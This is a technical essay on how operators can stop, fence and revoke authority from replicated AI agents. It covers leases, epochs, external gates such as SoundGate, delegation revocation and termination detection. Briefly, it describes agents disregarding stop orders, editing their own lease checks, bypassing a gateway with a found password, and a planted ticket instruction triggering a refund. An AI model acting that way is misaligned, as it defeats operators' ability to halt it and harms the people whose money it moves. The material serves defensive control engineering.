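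Gossip also requires a channel between copies that the operator may have wanted to isolate from each other. The agents in the July 2026 incident used a shared repository as a message board, so a gossip channel should carry only signed stop orders, and only the harnesses should have access to it.

### Decisions that do need agreement

Resuming an agent is harder than stopping it, because a copy may run only if no stop order is in force, and it can't be sure of that while a message may still be on its way. If one manager cancels a stop just as another issues a new one, the two messages may reach two copies in a different sequence, so that one copy resumes and the other halts. Numbering the orders lets each copy identify the latest one it has received, but not tell whether a later one exists. Everyone entitled to stop the agent therefore has to agree that no stop is outstanding before anyone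 resumes it. The operator can avoid cancelling the stop order by leaving the old run stopped forever and starting a new one under a new identity, but the decision to start it still requires that agreement.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of the sub-processes an agent has started or delegated. It also recommends pairing every means of interruption with a procedure for safe resumption, in case the interruption proves unwarranted. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

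Choosing a single survivor also requires agreement. The operator may want to stop 99 duplicates of the invoice agent and keep one. If the copies choose among themselves, they face the consensus problem, and a mistake could leave two survivors or none. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls such a choice "fateful" because electing one leader permanently rules out the others. The operator can avoid an election by naming the survivor. But if the operator's control service runs on several servers that can each issue orders, those servers have to agree on which copy to keep.

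As long as a new copy can register, the operator cannot call the list of copies complete. Keeping an agreed list of current members is known as the group membership problem. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, cite a proof that this problem has no solution in an asynchronous system with crashes, even if the system may shut down working members that it wrongly suspects of having crashed. The operator can send a stop order without such a list, but cannot show that it reached every copy.

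### What silence can tell the operator

Chandra and Toueg studied failure detectors, which are used to tell whether a silent process has crashed or is only slow. They are sometimes wrong. In a typical design, every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If process *p* hears nothing from process *q* within a time limit, *p* adds *q* to its list of suspects. If a message from *q* arrives later, *p* removes *q* from the list and lengthens the limit.

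"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" describes detectors by two properties. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, while accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still working. The paper's central result is that a very unreliable detector is enough for consensus if a majority of processes keep working. From some point on, each crashed process must be permanently suspected by at least one working process, and there must be one working process that no other working process suspects. The detector may keep making mistakes about all the others. If it doesn't meet these conditions, the processes may never decide, but they will not make conflicting decisions.

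An operator halting an agent must avoid such mistakes. A database that wrongly treats a working replica as failed may cause some delay, but an operator who wrongly concludes that a copy has stopped may leave it paying invoices. The operator therefore needs accuracy, which no time limit can guarantee when delays have no upper bound. Although a message from a copy proves that the copy was running when it sent the message, a silent copy may still be running.

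In Chandra and Toueg's model, a crashed process never recovers, but an agent can be restarted from a checkpoint. A correct report that a copy has crashed can therefore soon be out of date. The invoice agent, for example, was running again a minute after the engineer killed it.

When a process appeared to have failed, Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, instead removed it from all its groups, which in effect forced it to crash. Every mistake removed a healthy process, so Isis waited more than ten seconds before acting. That drawback largely disappears when the operator wants the copy gone anyway. But excluding a disconnected copy stops its effects only if the services it uses refuse its requests.

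### What a copy should do when it loses contact

During a network partition, a copy cut off from the operator cannot check whether the operator has issued a stop order, so the operator has to decide in advance how the copy should behave.

| Rule when contact is lost | If the operator has ordered a stop | If nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | Effects can continue until contact returns | Work continues normally |
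| Stop after a set time | Effects can continue until that time runs out | Every longer network fault interrupts the work |
| Hold effects after a set time, but keep preparing work | Effects can continue until that time runs out, and the copy keeps using computing power | Effects are late and may need checking before release |

Suppose a copy pays four invoices a minute and a partition lasts half an hour. If the copy keeps working, it can make 120 payments after the operator has ordered a stop. If it stops after ten seconds without contact, it will make at most one. But with this limit, any interruption longer than ten seconds halts the copy. If the operator's control service fails, all the copies halt, including those working correctly.

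A shorter limit reduces the number of payments made after a stop order but causes more false alarms. In Zhan and colleagues' containment system, a limit equal to the delay they had planned for would have repeatedly halted healthy copies at the busiest site.

Running the control service on several servers reduces the risk that its failure halts everything. With five servers, the operator can store the stop order on three, and each copy can check any three before it acts. At least one of the three it checks will have the order, because any two majorities overlap. If a network partition separates the servers, copies that cannot reach three of them have to stop.

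The CAP theorem describes the underlying trade-off: during a partition, a system cannot in general both keep answering requests and keep its answers consistent. Hellerstein proves that the trade-off arises only for tasks that are not monotonic in the extended sense of *Complete CALM*. Raising a stop flag avoids this trade-off because each side of the partition can spread the flag and combine its records with the other side's later. Paying invoices from a shared list is subject to it, because copies working on both sides may pay the same invoice twice. All but one side should therefore pause, even when nobody has ordered a stop.

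For an agent that makes payments, stopping or holding payments is therefore usually the better rule. Keeping the agent working makes sense when an interruption would do more harm than a late stop, as it might for an agent that controls a cooling system. Stopping after a set time resembles a lease, which is permission that lapses unless the operator renews it.

### An order binds only the copies that obey it

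A copy that receives the order may still ignore it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) distinguishes internal from external kill switches. An internal switch changes the agent itself, such as its weights or instructions, and requires privileged access. An external switch acts only through what the agent reads, such as a web page or tool output. Anyone who controls those inputs can use an external switch, but it works only if the model is disposed to accept correction, a property researchers call corrigibility.

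A gossip protocol could deliver a stop order to a thousand copies in 17 rounds, but any of the models could disregard it. A check in the harness is stronger because it can block an action whatever the model writes. However, this protects the operator only where the harness is intact. Someone who loads a leaked checkpoint into different software can leave the check out, and the restored agent would then receive the stop order, if at all, as text it could disregard.

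## Permission that expires and checks that refuse late actions

A stop order has to reach a copy to have any effect, whereas a lease expires without any message from the operator. Under a lease, the operator gives each copy permission to act for a fixed time, and the copy has to keep renewing it. To halt the copies, the operator stops granting renewals, and each copy loses its permission when its term ends. The same happens if a broken cable prevents renewal.

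*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for shared files. A workstation keeps a local copy of a file so that it doesn't have to contact the server for every read. During the lease, the server needs the workstation's approval to change the file. In one of the paper's examples, a workstation has a ten-second lease on a program file when someone installs a new version. The server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't reply, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change, without having to determine whether the workstation crashed or only lost its connection.

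Monitoring systems often treat silence differently. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, missing heartbeats tell the operator that contact is lost, but the agent keeps its permission to act. Heartbeats are messages that an agent sends regularly to show it is alive. If the server receives none for 2.5 times the usual interval, a time limit much like those in Chandra and Toueg's failure detectors, it labels the agent "unreachable" until the next message arrives. After a longer silence (the specification recommends 24 hours), the server may discard its information on the agent's current state, although the agent could still be running.

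### How long a lease can take to stop an agent

Suppose the controller, the service that grants leases, stops renewing them at time 0. Let *L* be the lease term, *ρ* the largest fraction by which a copy's clock can run slow, and *a* the longest time an action can take once it has begun. The worst case follows in four steps:

1. When the copy sends a renewal request, it notes the time on its own clock. If the controller grants the request, the lease lasts for *L* from that moment, however late the reply arrives.
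2. The controller granted the last request before time 0, so the copy must have sent it before time 0.
3. In a real time *t*, the copy's clock advances by at least (1 − *ρ*)*t*. The lease therefore expires after at most *L*/(1 − *ρ*), and the copy starts no action after that.
4. An action that began just before the lease expired can take another *a*.

The last effect therefore happens no later than

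*L*/(1 − *ρ*) + *a*

after the controller stops renewing. With a lease of 60 seconds and actions of up to 30 seconds, the bound is 90 seconds if the clocks are perfect. A clock that loses one part in 10,000, or about nine seconds a day, adds only 6 milliseconds. Even a clock that is one per cent slow adds just 0.6 seconds.

Network delay does not appear in the formula, so the bound holds during a partition of any length. This depends on the copy counting its lease from when it sent the request, as in step 1. If it counted from the arrival of the reply, a reply that spent ten minutes in a queue would start a fresh 60-second lease long after the controller had stopped renewing. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term by the message delay and an allowance for clock error. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), which describes software for supervising agents on high-performance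 computing clusters, follows step 1. Each machine counts from when it sent its heartbeat, using its own clock, and subtracts a safety margin.

The bound limits how long an agent can keep acting, but a fast agent can do a lot in 90 seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated an agent that lost its authorisation at the start and performed 100 operations per tick of a simulated clock.

| How the agent's permission ends | Unauthorised operations |
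|---|---|
| A 60-tick lease expires | 6,000 |
| The agent checks every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| A revocation notice arrives after 5 ticks | 500 |
| The agent has to check again after 50 operations | 50 |

The simulation involved no randomness, so these numbers only confirm the result of multiplying speed by time. The notice did well because it always arrived, but it might never arrive during a network partition. A limit on the number of operations caps the damage but not how long the agent can keep acting. For example, an agent that acts once an hour could spread 50 operations over two days. An operator can limit both by combining the cap with a lease.

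### What a short lease costs

If 10,000 copies each renew a 60-second lease every 30 seconds, the controller receives about 333 requests a second. The table compares three lease terms, assuming that copies renew halfway through the term, actions take up to 30 seconds and clocks are perfect.

| Lease term | Requests per second from 10,000 copies | Worst-case time until effects stop | Controller outage that halts every copy |
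|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,000 | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 333 | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 33 | 10.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

When the controller fails, the 10,000 copies have between 30 and 60 seconds left on their 60-second leases. They halt as the leases expire, and all have halted within a minute.

Shortening the term from 60 to 10 seconds multiplies the number of requests by six, but the worst case falls only from 90 to 40 seconds, because an action can still take 30 seconds. At that point, the operator may gain more by shortening actions.

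For files, Gray and Cheriton found that a lease of a few seconds provides most of the benefit. In their calculations for a system without file sharing, a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies consistent by 90 per cent compared with no lease. Total server traffic was only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expire. These figures reflect how programs read files on 1980s workstations, so operators of agents would need to measure their own traffic.

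With a lease term of zero, a copy must get permission before every action. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a product of this kind from their company, Aurite AI. Its credentials expire within minutes, and the system also checks a kill switch before authorising each action, so a stop applies from the next action. However, every action has to wait for this check, and if the checking service fails, the system immediately denies all actions. The paper explains the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

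A controller that crashes may lose its record of which leases it has granted. In Gray and Cheriton's solution, it saves only the longest term it has granted and waits that long after restarting, by which time all the old leases have expired. A controller for agents must also save the decision to stop them, or it will resume renewing their leases when it restarts.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and leasing it any others. During a controller outage, the invoice agent could then keep reading invoices but not pay them. The proposal is untested, and an expired lease would stop only the actions that the operator had chosen to lease.

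### When a paused process wakes up

Suppose a copy of the invoice agent checks its lease at 14:00:50 and finds ten seconds left. The host suspends the virtual machine before the next instruction, which sends a payment. When the host resumes the machine at 14:20, the program sends the payment because it has already done its check, even though the lease expired nineteen minutes earlier. A second check just before the payment would not help, because the pause could come after that one too. In the formula, *a* no longer has an upper limit.

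Snapshots make this worse. A snapshot of a running sandbox includes the agent's record of its lease, and some system clocks don't count the time a machine spends suspended. If someone restores a copy a week later, it may calculate that its lease still has ten seconds left. In effect, its clock has run so slowly that *ρ* is close to 1, which makes the first term of the bound very large.

A lease that the holder checks also works only if the holder is honest. Gray and Cheriton's leases guarantee correctness only when faults are not Byzantine. If an agent can change the code that checks its lease, it can continue after the lease expires. The operator needs a check at the resource itself to block both late and dishonest copies.

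### Epochs and fences

An epoch is a number that only increases and marks which grant of authority is current. A fence is a check at the protected resource that refuses requests from an outdated epoch. For the invoice agent, they work as follows:

1. The controller grants copy A a lease with epoch 7, and the payment gateway records 7 as the current epoch.
2. A attaches its epoch to every payment request.
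3. A pauses, and its lease expires.
4. The controller raises the epoch to 8. The gateway saves the new number in storage that survives a crash.
5. A wakes up and sends a payment with epoch 7.
6. The gateway compares 7 with 8 and refuses the payment.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a similar example under the heading "A lease is not write authority". Worker A is alive and working correctly, but nobody has told it that worker B has taken over. The target refuses A's change because it carries an old epoch. B's change carries the current epoch but must still pass the usual validation.

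When a new worker takes over, its first request can carry the new epoch to the resource. A halted agent has no successor to send that request, so the operator has to raise the epoch at the gateway directly. Otherwise 7 would remain the highest epoch the gateway had received, and the gateway would accept A's late payment.

The gateway must also check the epoch at the moment it commits the payment. If it checks before queueing the payment, the epoch may change while the payment waits. The agent must not be able to choose its own epoch, or it could claim the current one. To prevent this, the controller can sign the epoch number, or the gateway can look it up from the caller's credential.

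With a fence, effects stop once the operator has updated the gateway and any payments already past the check have finished. The delay doesn't depend on the copy's clock or on anyone finding the copy. Leases are still useful where the operator can't update every gateway quickly or where a service can't check epochs.

Operators of server clusters used a blunter form of fencing long before AI agents existed. Before a standby server takes over from one that seems to have failed, the cluster software either cuts power to the old server through a remotely controlled switch or tells the shared storage to refuse its requests. Neither method needs the old server's cooperation, but to stop an agent this way, the operator has to know which machine the copy is on. Cutting the power also stops everything else on the machine, can't recall messages already sent, and may lead a scheduler to restart the agent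 elsewhere. Cutting off storage prevents the server from changing shared files but not from sending emails. Chips can also enforce leases by refusing to run without a current permission.

### How agent frameworks respond to a stop

Most agent frameworks have their own controls for approving, cancelling and timing out actions. *Stop Means Stop*, in which Khan found that none of six frameworks could be relied on to stop fully, tested these controls against four rules:

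- While a run waits for a person's approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- After a pause and resumption, each action takes effect at most once.
- Once the operator sees a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

To separate the framework's behaviour from the model's, Khan used small scripted workflows without a model.

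| Framework | Another action took effect during an approval pause | An action repeated after resuming | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
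| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reported the timeout only after the action had finished |

Some of these results depend on how the tool runs. In LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK, cancellation failed for tools running on a separate worker thread but worked for tools written so that Python could interrupt them. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

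The approval failure happens because a framework may carry out several actions in one step. If one of them needs approval, the framework pauses that action and lets the others continue. For example, the invoice agent might ask for permission to pay invoice 118 and, in the same step, email the supplier that the payment is on its way. By the time the manager rejects the payment, the supplier has already been told to expect it. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that could run in the same step as the pause took effect before the decision, while none of the 694 actions that belonged to later steps or depended on the approval did.

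Khan then connected real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tended to trigger the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. Out of 300 runs with each model, this happened in 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama-3.3-70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. Whenever a model requested the actions together, the framework let one take effect during the pause.

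The overall rate of 18 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary use, since Khan designed the tasks to make models request a controlled action and a harmless lookup together, and newer models may behave differently. On a separate benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly made changes one at a time, and none of their 71 batches containing a controlled action also included a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An operator therefore can't rely on a model to request actions one at a time.

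A durable-execution system such as Temporal solves only part of the problem. In Khan's tests, Temporal did not repeat a completed action when it replayed a run. But other actions still took effect during an approval pause, and a tool that sent no heartbeats finished its action after cancellation. Neither behavior contradicts Temporal's documentation.

### An external gate

Khan built SoundGate, a program that runs outside the framework and has to release each action before a tool carries it out. The tool sends it the identifier of the run, an idempotency key for recognising repeats, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then follows these rules in order:

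1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The first rule works like a fence. A tool that survives the cancellation can continue computing, but SoundGate refuses the action when the tool submits it. Unlike raising an epoch for the whole agent, cancelling a run blocks only that run. If a scheduler restarts the agent under a new run identifier, SoundGate will treat it as a new run, so the operator still has to change the desired state in the scheduler.

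SoundGate let no action through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. It also prevented the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks. In another test, the model read a support ticket containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. In 121 of 400 runs, the model requested the refund alongside other actions, and without SoundGate the framework issued it during the approval pause every time. SoundGate held all of these refunds. It does not detect such attacks, but it gives a person time to reject the resulting action.

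A gate that refused everything would also pass these tests, so Khan checked that SoundGate let legitimate work through. In 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

The delay depends mainly on how SoundGate keeps its records. With records in memory, the median delay was about 0.05 milliseconds. Saving each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash cannot erase it, took around 7 to 11 milliseconds. SoundGate could then handle about 12,000 actions a second from 128 simultaneous clients. A version on three servers had a median delay of 21.5 milliseconds when Khan simulated a 10-millisecond network round trip. These delays are all short compared with the seconds a model may need to choose its next action. After Khan killed the lead server, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused to repeat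 an action that the first had released.

If no server is available, tools have to treat the lack of a response as a refusal, so all controlled actions stop. SoundGate also can't recall a payment it has already released. The worst case therefore still includes the time for an action already under way.

Khan checked SoundGate's decision rules with mathematical proofs and exhaustive searches of their possible states. Random testing and these formal checks exposed two bugs during development, one of which could have released the same action twice. The proofs cover a model of the rules, which Khan then compared with the actual program over 12 million random operations and found no difference.

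### Complete mediation

All of SoundGate's results depend on complete mediation, the condition that every path to an effect passes through the check. A tool that a developer forgot to connect to the check can still act after a stop. A fence at the payment gateway has the same limitation, because if the invoice agent finds a bank password in a file, it can pay without going through the gateway.

Khan's Python code for connecting a tool has 22 lines and requires no changes to the frameworks. Finding every tool in a large system is harder. Khan wrote a program that scans source code for direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls determined while the software is running and calls inside other companies' code.

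The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly. Khan used Linux to restrict tools so that SoundGate was the only network address they could reach. If a developer then forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, the tool gets an error the first time it tries to contact anything else. Without the restriction, the tool would bypass SoundGate and the mistake would go unnoticed. These network tests used scripted agents, which don't need to contact a model. A real agent does, so the operator has to either separate the part that calls the model from the tools or allow the connection to the model as well.

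Network restrictions do not stop a tool from writing to a shared folder that another program uses to send payments. Khan therefore added rules that block writing files, contacting other local programs and sharing memory. In a test, the rules blocked all three routes, which a tool without network access could otherwise use. Linux can also let a tool write to one working folder while blocking writes elsewhere. These protections do not stop a tool that exploits a flaw in the operating system, and Khan did not test equivalents for other operating systems.

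### Withdrawing authority that agents have passed on

An agent can give part of its authority to other agents, so an operator who withdraws that agent's credential also has to deal with theirs. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a scheme called heartbeat-bound hierarchical credentials, which extends leases to these delegated credentials. A parent agent has to keep proving that it is live, and its children's credentials lapse when the proofs stop.

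In any such chain, delays can add up. Suppose the operator stops renewing a planner's 60-second credential. Just before it expires, the planner renews a worker's credential for 60 seconds, and the worker does the same for a helper just before its own expires. The helper can then act for almost three minutes after the operator's last renewal. To avoid this, the issuer should never let a child's credential outlast its parent's. All of them then expire within the original 60 seconds, apart from clock error and actions already under way.

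An agent may also have authority from more than one source. Suppose a finance planner and an audit planner both authorise the same agent to look up suppliers. If the company withdraws the finance planner's delegation, the lookup agent should still be able to work for the auditors. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose authority. Let *G* be the network of delegations and reach(*G*) the agents connected to a trusted starting point by a chain of valid delegations. Withdrawing a delegation *e* should affect

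reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}),

the agents that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none after it.

A simpler method, called a tree cascade, revokes the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. The comparison covered 25 combinations of LangGraph workflows and inputs, each run 20 times. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent every time and the tree cascade revoked it every time. Another common method revokes agents only within the organisation that withdraws the delegation. In all 880 cases where the effects extended to another organisation, it left some agents with authority they should have lost.

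When an operator withdraws several delegations at once, the software should calculate the effect of the whole set, especially because operators are likely to withdraw many together in an emergency. If the company withdraws both the finance and the audit delegation, the lookup agent should lose all authority. But software that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other delegation as still in force each time, so it will revoke no agents. In tests on random networks, combining separately calculated answers missed at least one agent that should have been revoked in about 21 per cent of cases.

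For networks of 2,000 agents, this calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. A gateway only has to do this when a revocation arrives, so it does not slow down every action. The rule assumes that any one valid chain is enough to authorise an agent, so it wouldn't suit a company that requires two managers to approve.

VERA also addresses a narrower problem than a stop order does. If the lookup agent itself is misbehaving, it should not keep the authority it has from its other source, so the operator has to withdraw every delegation to it or revoke its identity.

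### The delay before every gateway refuses

A gateway may keep accepting an agent's actions after the decision to revoke its authority. Gateways often keep a local copy of an agent's permissions so that they don't have to ask a central service each time. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a revocation is held up on its way to a gateway.

Their system had eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver accepted the revocation, saved it and reported success to the sender, but its gateways did not receive it. Of the 225 test calls, 112 went to those gateways, which allowed them all, and every one took effect. The result was the same in 30 repetitions on each of two separately built systems. When the researchers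 restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. About half the calls got through because the researchers had assigned that many to the blocked gateways, so the share does not show how often such faults occur.

A separate experiment used a real agent that could react to refusals. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and all failed. When part of the path was blocked, it made 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The refusals probably led the agent to give up sooner.

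The operator can therefore start counting a guarantee's time limit only after each gateway confirms that it now refuses the agent. A success message from the receiver is not enough. Even confirmation from every gateway doesn't prove that all work has ended. Liu and colleagues point out that no protocol can deliver a revocation to a gateway that is unreachable.

The gateway's own stored permissions can expire, however. If each gateway must refresh them every 60 seconds and refuses requests when it can't, a cut-off gateway will stop accepting the agent's calls within the same bound as before, which is the lease term, corrected for the gateway's clock, plus the longest action already under way. The operator only has to trust the gateway's clock and software, not the agent's. But a gateway that loses its connection will also block every healthy agent that uses it.

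## Confirming that no work is left running

Blocking the invoice agent at a gateway stops payments through that gateway, but the agent's work may continue elsewhere. The company needs to know whether that work has ended before starting a corrected agent on the same invoices. Otherwise, a leftover task from the old run could pay some of them again.

Checking whether every process is idle can miss unfinished work, even if every process reports its state correctly. Suppose the invoice agent has divided its work among several agents, and one of them sends a task to another and then has nothing left to do. Both agents are idle while the task is in transit, but work starts again when it arrives.

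### Detecting when delegated work has finished

Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) describes the usual model. An active process may become idle at any time. Only an active process can send a message, and an idle process becomes active only when it receives one. Under these rules, the work has finished exactly when every process is idle and no message is in transit.

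Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem for work that spreads from a single starting point. In their method, an agent must return a signal to the sender of every message it receives. It can return most signals at any time, but it holds back the signal for the message that set it to work until it has finished, returned all its other signals and received a signal for every message it sent.

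Suppose a planner delegates work to a checker and a payer, and the checker consults a lookup agent. The table shows how many signals each agent is waiting for.

| Step | Planner | Checker | Payer | Lookup agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The operator gives the planner a task. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The planner sends tasks to the checker and the payer, then becomes idle. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The checker sends a request to the lookup agent, then becomes idle. | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
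| 4. The payer finishes and signals the planner. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. The request arrives, and the lookup agent asks the payer to pay invoice 118. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. The payer pays and signals the lookup agent. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. The lookup agent signals the checker. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. The checker signals the planner. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. The planner signals the operator. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

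After step 4, all four agents are idle, but the checker's request is still in transit and will lead to a payment. Because the checker is waiting for a signal, it has not sent one to the planner, and the planner has not sent one to the operator.

The final signal cannot reach the operator before all the work is done. Each agent that still owes a signal is linked to the agent that set it to work, and these links form a tree with the operator at the root. An agent can leave the tree only when no other agent is below it. The payer leaves in step 4 and rejoins below the lookup agent in step 5. When the planner signals the operator, no agents remain below the operator.

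The method needs one signal for every message, so this example has five messages and five signals. According to Matocha and Camp, no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. But a misbehaving agent could send its signal and keep working, so the software around each agent should send the signals instead of the model.

*Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) describes a method based on counting messages. Each process counts the messages it has sent and the messages it has received. If the operator could read all the counts at the same instant, equal totals for sent and received would show that no message was in transit. In practice the operator reads the counts at different moments, and the totals can match by accident. For example, a checker agent might report that it is idle and has sent and received nothing. A payer agent then sends it a question,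 gets an answer, finishes, and reports one message sent and one received. The reported totals are now one sent and one received, but the checker may still be working on something the question prompted.

*A Survey of Parallel A* (2017) explains Mattern's solution, which is to collect the totals twice. Let *R*₁ be the number of messages received according to the first round, and *S*₂ the number sent according to the second. At any time *t* between the rounds, let *R*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) be the true totals. The totals never fall, and nobody can receive a message before someone sends it, so

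*R*₁ ≤ *R*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *S*₂.

If *R*₁ equals *S*₂, all four numbers are equal, which means that no message was in transit at time *t* and no process had received one since its first report. If processes report only when they are idle, they were all still idle at *t*, and the work had ended. In the example, *R*₁ is 1 but *S*₂ is at least 2, because the second round includes the checker's answer, so the operator has to try again.

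### When a stopped agent may come back

A killed agent sends no signals and reports no totals, so either method could wait for it forever. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) adapts a counting method in which idle processes pass a running total around a ring. The adapted version keeps separate counts for each process so that the others can discard the counts of any that crash. It needs a failure detector that finds every crash and never reports a false one. Engineers can build such a detector if they know upper limits on network delay and computing time. An operator who cuts the power to a machine needs no detector to know that its processes have stopped.

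The method also assumes that a crashed process never returns, but a supervisor can restore an agent from a checkpoint. In *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal (2007) prove that when crashed processes can recover, termination detection is impossible unless the algorithm can tell a temporary stop from a permanent one. Suppose the only active process crashes. If it never recovers, the work is over, and a correct algorithm must eventually announce this. But the process might recover just after the announcement and continue working. The algorithm has the same information in both cases up to the announcement, so it would wrongly announce termination in the second case too.

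The engineer who killed the invoice agent at 14:00 was in this position. To get a reliable answer, the engineer first has to prevent a restart or ensure that a restarted agent can't act. Freiling and colleagues also give an algorithm that may wrongly announce termination a limited number of times before it settles on the right answer. They recommend it where a false announcement only affects performance, so it isn't suitable for deciding whether payments have ended.

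### What idle processes can hide

Agents often break the rule that only a message can activate an idle process, because timers and outside services can also start work. The table draws on the evidence Zhu and Wang require from each kind of provider before they count its work as closed.

| Where work can wait | What can happen later | Evidence that the work has ended |
|---|---|---|
| A queue or scheduler | A job starts at a set time, or a worker retries it | The queue refuses work from the old epoch, and its log accounts for every message it had accepted |
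| A webhook, an address that another service calls when something happens | A delivery notice starts a new run | The trigger is off, and the log accounts for every earlier call |
| A reservation, such as a hold on money | The provider turns the hold into a payment | The provider refuses the old authority and confirms how each reservation ended |
| A delegated credential | Another agent uses a credential derived from the original | The issuer refuses the original and everything derived from it, and stored permissions have expired |
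| Another company's agent | The agent continues, or passes the task on | The company confirms the final status of the task and of any tasks its agent delegated |

An operator can also make the opposite mistake of thinking that work is still running because a process is busy, when the work they wanted to stop has ended and the process is working for someone else. Zhu and Wang therefore ask whether a withdrawn authority can still cause an effect. They call the authority quiescent when no process, message or stored task can use it to cause one.

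### Certifying that an authority has ended

Their protocol withdraws one authority at a time, such as the finance department's permission for the invoice run. It works as follows:

1. Advance the epoch. In a single transaction, a central ledger moves the authority from epoch 7 to epoch 8. It also freezes a list of the systems through which the authority can act and a list of the handoffs already sent. Nobody can now issue new permissions under epoch 7, but existing work can continue.
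2. Find the work that depends on the authority. Each task has a record of the authority it actually relies on.
3. Fence each provider. The provider's fence refuses epoch 7 from a definite point in the provider's own log. The provider issues a receipt for every relevant effect it accepted before that point. Nobody has to compare clocks between companies.
4. Account for every handoff. Each one has a unique number and must end in exactly one way: the recipient accepts responsibility for it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline.
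5. Collect signed certificates. Each provider certifies its fence, its remaining work and its handoffs, and may sign only after the supporting evidence is in its log.
6. Combine the certificates. An independent verifier checks that they all concern the same withdrawal, that every listed system has reported and that the handoffs match.

Without step 4, a message still in transit between two providers could go unnoticed, because the sender could truthfully certify that it had nothing left to send, and the recipient that nothing had arrived. Unique numbers are also safer than totals such as Mattern's if the network can lose or repeat messages, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a total.

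Zhu and Wang illustrate the protocol with a worker that serves two independent authorities, A and B. Suppose A belongs to the finance department and B to the purchasing department. An agent working under A has queued a task for the worker and reserved money at the bank. The controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. The worker can still take the task from the queue and turn the reservation into a payment.

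Deleting the worker would prevent this payment but also end its work for purchasing. Under the protocol, the bank's fence blocks the payment because the payment relies on A's old epoch, and the worker continues its tasks for B.

If B alone can authorise the same payment, the system can transfer the task to B. The transfer requires a new authorisation decision and a single-use receipt, and the task must remain unchanged. Relabelling the task without a new decision would leave it running on A's authority. If the company requires approval from both departments, B's approval is not enough and the task must end.

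### What the tests and the proof establish

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 scripted cases, using a local ledger instead of a real bank or other provider. In the main comparison, a worker scheduled the same kind of effect before the controller intervened.

| What the controller did | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | 2 | The system accepted it both times |
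| Advanced the epoch without a fence | 1 | The system accepted it |
| Advanced the epoch and installed a fence | 2 | The fence refused it both times |
| Did the same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | The fence refused it |
| Did the same while another process still held the old state | 1 | The fence refused it |

The results matched expectations in all 17 cases, and a separately written checker confirmed every result. The researchers also falsified 44 records and recalculated their digital fingerprints to hide the changes, and the checker rejected all 44.

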